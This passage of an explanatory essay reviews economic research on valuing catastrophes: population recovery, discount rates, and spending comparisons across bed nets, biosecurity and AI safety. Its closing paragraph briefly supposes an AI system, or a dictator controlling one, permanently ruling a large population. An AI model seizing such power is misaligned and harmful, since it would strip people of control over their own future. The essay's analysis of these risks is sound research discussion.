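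These estimates are for small changes in a stable population. If they also held for a permanent halving, long-run income per person would be between 11% and 43% lower. Income would fall gradually, because survivors would inherit existing knowledge and lose it only as forgetting outpaced discovery. But wages would change after a war that destroyed half the people and half the capital, so births could change too, and the population loss might not be exactly 50%. The long-term value ratio counts only the number of lives, so a ratio of 1 understates the harm if future people would be poorer as well as fewer.

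Eden and Kuruc left climate change out of their main model, partly because population responds too slowly to birth rates to affect emissions much in the coming decades. That reason does not apply to a catastrophe, which could cut population and emissions at once. Kuruc (2026) also argued that the evidence for a smaller population raising living standards through environmental benefits is weaker than many people think.

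In *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, Kuruc (2024) questioned whether faster discovery makes anyone's life better. A larger population brings ideas sooner, but it also brings forward the people who would benefit from them. Suppose 20 billion people will ever live, each for 100 years, and some invention takes a trillion person-years of effort. If 10 billion people live in each of two centuries, the invention arrives as the first century ends, so the first 10 billion never have it and the next 10 billion have it all their lives. If all 20 billion live at once, it arrives after 50 years and everyone has it for half their life. In both cases, people live a trillion person-years without the invention and a trillion with it.

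The two totals match exactly only if twice as many people produce twice as many ideas and no ideas are forgotten. Kuruc found that, with moderately diminishing returns to research, a larger population makes each person worse off if knowledge decays by 0.1% a year but better off if it decays by 0.3%. In Eden and Kuruc's model, forgetting eventually stops progress, so people in a smaller population remain poorer indefinitely. There is little evidence about how fast knowledge decays.

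If population mainly sets the pace of history, the more important question is how many people will ever live, which depends on what ends humanity. If an asteroid strikes on a fixed date, halving the population halves the number of lives before then. If humanity dies out when it invents a dangerous technology, such as advanced AI in Kuruc's example, a population half the size takes twice as long to reach the invention, so the same number of people live. Kuruc considered this case among the most plausible, citing forecasts in which natural causes account for only a tiny part of the risk of extinction by 2100. But in several of the other cases a larger population leads to more lives, and Kuruc concluded that this is probably true on balance.

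Alexandrie and Eden treated a permanent 50% fall in population as a 50% loss of future lives, which is right only if humanity lasts equally long either way. If a dangerous invention will end humanity after a fixed number of person-years, a war that permanently halves the population hardly reduces the number of future lives. The war's long-term value ratio is then close to zero even though population never recovers. Neither Kuruc nor Alexandrie and Eden discussed this problem.

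### Objections to the framework

The framework treats each catastrophe as a separate item in the budget, but most spending lowers the risk of many catastrophes. A stockpile of protective equipment makes a mild epidemic less harmful and may also prevent one that would kill everyone. Governments can balance spending between programmes, but not between degrees of severity. By the same algebra, each programme's ratio is then an average of the ratios for the events it helps prevent, weighted by how many present lives it saves in each. If population always recovers fully and 2% of the lives that a pandemic programme saves come from preventing extinction, its ratio is about 0.02. Averaging narrows the differences between programmes, including those meant to prevent extinction, because they also prevent smaller disasters. If all losses are permanent and proportional, averaging has no effect because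 every ratio is 1.

A more damaging objection is that governments may not have balanced their spending across risks. The framework allows for a total budget that is too small, but not for one that is badly divided. If governments sensibly spend nothing on a risk because even the first dollar would save too few present lives, the ratio overstates what a philanthropist can achieve by spending on it. If they have neglected the risk by mistake, the first dollars may do an unusual amount of good, and the ratio understates their value. Governments have long experience of floods and epidemics but none of extinction, so they could easily have neglected extinction more. Preventing it could then be the best use of extra money even if every catastrophe had a ratio of 1.

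Malthusian limits could also return. Evolution might favour people who want large families, or AI might expand production until energy or land runs short. Alexandrie and Eden noted that other researchers doubt the evolutionary argument and that birth rates in many countries are now too low to keep population stable. But a future in which population grows until resources run short could contain so many people that even a small chance of it accounts for most expected future lives. Suppose there is a 10% chance that population eventually reaches such a limit and is then 1,000 times as large as it would otherwise be. About 99% of expected future lives would be in that scenario. If population would recover from a war in that scenario but not otherwise, the war's ratio is only about 0.01.

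Alexandrie and Eden accepted that the case for putting extinction first is stronger in such a future. They replied that philanthropists could still have other good options, such as protecting the resources that limit population. For instance, if humanity eventually spreads between galaxies, each year of delay makes about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently inaccessible, so starting sooner would raise the final population. But they acknowledged that earlier research had generally found preventing extinction much more cost-effective than speeding up expansion into space, and that their ratio does not apply if governments spend nothing on such expansion.

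## What the results imply for spending on catastrophic risks, including AI

None of Eden's papers on discounting or population is about the risks from AI. Alexandrie and Eden mention AI as a possible source of catastrophe, alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and as a possible cause of rapid growth. They also compare the cost of preventing extinction with the cost of another way to help future people. Any conclusion about AI spending has to be inferred from their work and depends heavily on other researchers' estimates.

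### Bed nets and capital against biosecurity

Alexandrie and Eden imagined a programme that gives bed nets to people at risk of malaria and adds enough capital to keep the capital-labour ratio constant. In the Barro-Becker model, this makes the population permanently larger.

They took the cost of saving a life with bed nets, about $5,000, from the charity evaluator GiveWell. To find the cost of the capital, they started with world output of about $12,000 per person a year. About a third of this, $4,000, goes to the owners of capital. They assumed that capital earns 5% a year after losing 5% to wear and tear, so $4,000 is 10% of the capital stock per person, which must be $40,000. Saving a life and adding the matching capital therefore costs $45,000, and $100 pays for about 0.0022 of a life. With 8 billion people alive now and 10^24 expected future lives,

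future lives per $100 = 0.0022 × 10^24 / (8 × 10^9) = 2.75 × 10^11

The figure of 10^24 comes from Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They estimated that $100 spent on biosecurity saves 2 × 10^8 future lives, assuming $250 billion would reduce a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction from a pandemic by 1%. By these estimates, bed nets and capital do over 1,000 times as much good as biosecurity.

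Alexandrie and Eden warned readers not to take their estimate literally. It assumes that the Barro-Becker model holds indefinitely, although cloning or mind uploading could change how people reproduce. It also assumes that the returns on the capital go to the people whose lives the nets save, and that the money comes from consumption, not from other investments. They called the programme unconventional and perhaps politically impractical, and offered it only to show that something other than preventing extinction could be as cost-effective.

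They did not include Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI, which is higher than their own. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that the chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Spending $100 would then do as much good as saving a trillion lives, about 3.6 times as much as bed nets and capital. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledged that there is no hard quantitative evidence for such estimates.

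| Use of $100 | Future lives saved | Implied cost of saving one present life |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 3 × 10^5 | $42 billion |
| Biosecurity | 2 × 10^8 | $63 million |
| Bed nets and capital | 2.75 × 10^11 | $45,000 |
| AI safety | 10^12 | $12,500 |

The last column converts each reduction in extinction risk into lives saved among the 8 billion people alive today, assuming that the AI catastrophe would kill everyone. These figures are a problem for the comparison because Alexandrie and Eden's framework assumes that governments have balanced their spending. If they had, bed nets with capital and biosecurity would save present lives at the same cost and do equally well in the long run. But bed nets with capital save a present life for $45,000, while biosecurity does so for $63 million.

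Part of the gap exists because the biosecurity estimate counts only pandemics that kill everyone, although the same spending would also prevent smaller ones. The rest must come from errors in the estimates or from governments that have not balanced their spending. Governments routinely pay far more than $5,000 to save one of their own citizens, so the second explanation is probably at least partly right. A philanthropist therefore can't rely on the long-term value ratio alone and still has to estimate what each programme achieves per dollar.

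The assumption that the gain lasts is also doubtful, because Alexandrie and Eden's calculation combines a population estimate that depends on a resource limit with a model of births that has no fixed limit. Greaves and MacAskill reached that estimate, 10^24 future lives, by considering futures in which humanity settles space or creates digital minds, and in which population reaches the most that the available resources can support. In those futures, saving someone from malaria today would not raise the final population. To match biosecurity, the larger population would have to persist across only about 0.07% of future lives, but if it persisted only in a future confined to Earth, with 10^14 lives, $100 would buy about 28 future lives.

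The capital makes up eight-ninths of the programme's cost, so it is worth buying only if bed nets alone would have less than a ninth of the long-run effect per life saved. If social norms determine family size, the nets have a permanent effect without the capital, and the same calculation gives 2.5 × 10^12 future lives per $100. That is more than Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI safety, so the order of the two best options depends on the model of births.

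### How soon the harm would come

All these estimates give future lives full weight. A government that discounts the future will value prevention less, but how much less depends mainly on when the catastrophe would happen. The present value of a loss of $1 trillion is as follows:

| Years until the loss | At 1.5% | At 6% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $862 billion | $558 billion | 1.5 |
| 20 | $742 billion | $312 billion | 2.4 |
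| 50 | $475 billion | $54 billion | 8.7 |
| 100 | $226 billion | $3 billion | 77 |

Extinction would also prevent all later consumption, and the discount rate determines how much weight that loss gets. If consumption would otherwise stay constant forever, about 95% of the lost value falls within 50 years of the catastrophe at a 6% rate, compared with just over half at 1.5%. A policymaker who uses 6% therefore has reason to prevent extinction mostly for the sake of people now alive and their children, which can still be a strong reason if the danger is close.

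Some forecasters expect very capable AI within a few years. Over two years, the choice between a 1.5% and a 6% discount rate changes a present value by about 9%. Uncertainty about the size of the risk matters far more than the discount rate over such a short period, although a catastrophe could come much later than the technology, or not at all.

### Spending to protect people now alive

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley applied ordinary cost-benefit analysis to a package of US government measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of such a catastrophe from these three sources at about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade.

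Shulman and Thornley projected that the package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% for ten years, it is $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans alive today. They thought a reduction of 0.5 percentage points more likely, which makes the benefits over five times the cost. If the calculation also uses $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

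The estimated reduction in risk is the weakest part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley supported it by imagining many worlds like ours and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their most cautious assumptions, the package does not pay for itself if the reduction is below about 0.06 percentage points. They allowed up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. By the same arithmetic, this spending pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That threshold is much lower than the one for the whole package, but Shulman and Thornley did not estimate the effect of the AI measures separately.

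*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the economist Charles Jones, who thanked Eden for comments on his work, considers AI alone. In its model, people face a single 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. Jones valued the remaining life of an average American at $10 million, about 180 years of consumption, and gave no weight to future generations.

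With these assumptions, the best policy was to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations that varied the assumptions. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations, although in 33% of them it was best to spend nothing. Counting one future generation as large as today's raised the main estimate from 15.8% to 29.5%.

The 15.8% figure is inconsistent with Jones's own inputs. The average American would have about 30 years left at the time of the catastrophe, and Jones valued those years today at about 120 years of consumption. Removing the avoidable risk of 0.5% is therefore worth about 0.6 of a year's income. But spending 15.8% of income a year for a decade costs nearly 1.6 years' income and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The discrepancy arises because the March 2025 version counts ten years of spending toward reducing the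 risk but only one year toward the cost.

At a 1% risk, if the cost includes all ten years, the first dollar brings a benefit of about 42 cents, so the best policy is to spend nothing. Some spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower of the median estimates in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cited, the corrected calculation supports spending about 8% of GDP a year. The case for very large spending therefore depends on a higher risk than Jones's main estimate, more effective ways to reduce the risk, or some concern for future generations.

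### What Eden's discount-rate result adds

Shulman and Thornley's package passes a cost-benefit test at a discount rate of 7%, so a government can support it without the low rate that leads to favouring the young. Eden did not apply her result to catastrophes, but it has an implication for governments that justify such spending with a near-zero generational rate. They should make the old pay for the programme, perhaps by cutting pensions, unless they avoid that conclusion in one of the other ways.

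Shulman and Thornley expected similar cuts for a different reason. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would cut Social Security and many kinds of medical care, because this spending does little to help humanity survive. They argued that voters would reject such a policy and that people concerned about the far future should campaign for ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. They also wanted governments to pay for refuges to help civilisation recover from a catastrophe, if enough people today were willing to fund them.

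Eden's discount-rate paper does not put a value on preventing extinction. Her model assumes that every generation is the same size and is always followed by another, so no policy affects how many people ever live. Someone could care equally about everyone who will live and still deny that it is bad for fewer people to come into existence. The paper therefore supports neither side in the debate over how much extinction matters.

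The risk of extinction enters Eden's calculations only through Stern's generational rate of 0.1%. If the number of births stays constant, this rate gives all future generations together about as much weight as 1,000 years of births. At 10 billion lives a century, that is 10^11 lives, or one ten-trillionth of Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of the number of future lives. A rate close to zero can thus remove almost all the value they assign to the future. Keeping the rate fixed when evaluating a policy to prevent extinction is also a mistake, because a successful policy would lower the risk it represents.

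### Background risk and machine labour

If humanity is likely to die out soon anyway, preventing one cause of extinction saves fewer future lives. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* starts with a simple model in which each century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk of extinction is 20% per century, and nearly 1,000 if it is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century in either case, because a higher risk makes the cut more likely to prevent extinction but also shortens the future that survivors can expect.

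*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies this reasoning to an earlier estimate that biosecurity spending saves a year of life for $18 to $50. Including a total extinction risk of 20% per century raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. With a total risk of 1%, the original estimate hardly changes.

Background risk also reduces the benefit of a permanently larger population. If the future is worth only four centuries of 10 billion lives each, bed nets and capital add about 0.011 future lives per $100, instead of 275 billion. But background risk barely weakens a case for prevention based on people now alive.

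Preventing extinction can still have enormous long-run value if the risk is high now but will soon fall. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later century. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 20 centuries of human life, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stayed at 20%. AI could fit this pattern if the danger comes mainly from a single transition to more capable systems. If each new generation of systems brings a similar danger, the risk would not fall and the simple model would be closer to the truth. Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for a lasting fall in risk.

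High background risk strengthens Alexandrie and Eden's challenge to prioritising extinction over disasters that leave survivors, because population is then less likely to grow until it reaches resource limits. But they noted that growth in machine labour could bring those limits back, which would restore the assumption that population recovers after a disaster and weaken their challenge. AI could therefore increase the risk of extinction while also making extinction more important to prevent than a disaster that leaves survivors.

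Some AI catastrophes might not reduce population. Greaves and MacAskill described futures in which an AI system, or a dictator who controls one, permanently rules a very large population. The long-term value ratio counts only the number of lives, so it does not cover this kind of loss. If it included wellbeing, a takeover that killed few people but made nearly all later lives much worse could have a ratio far above 1.
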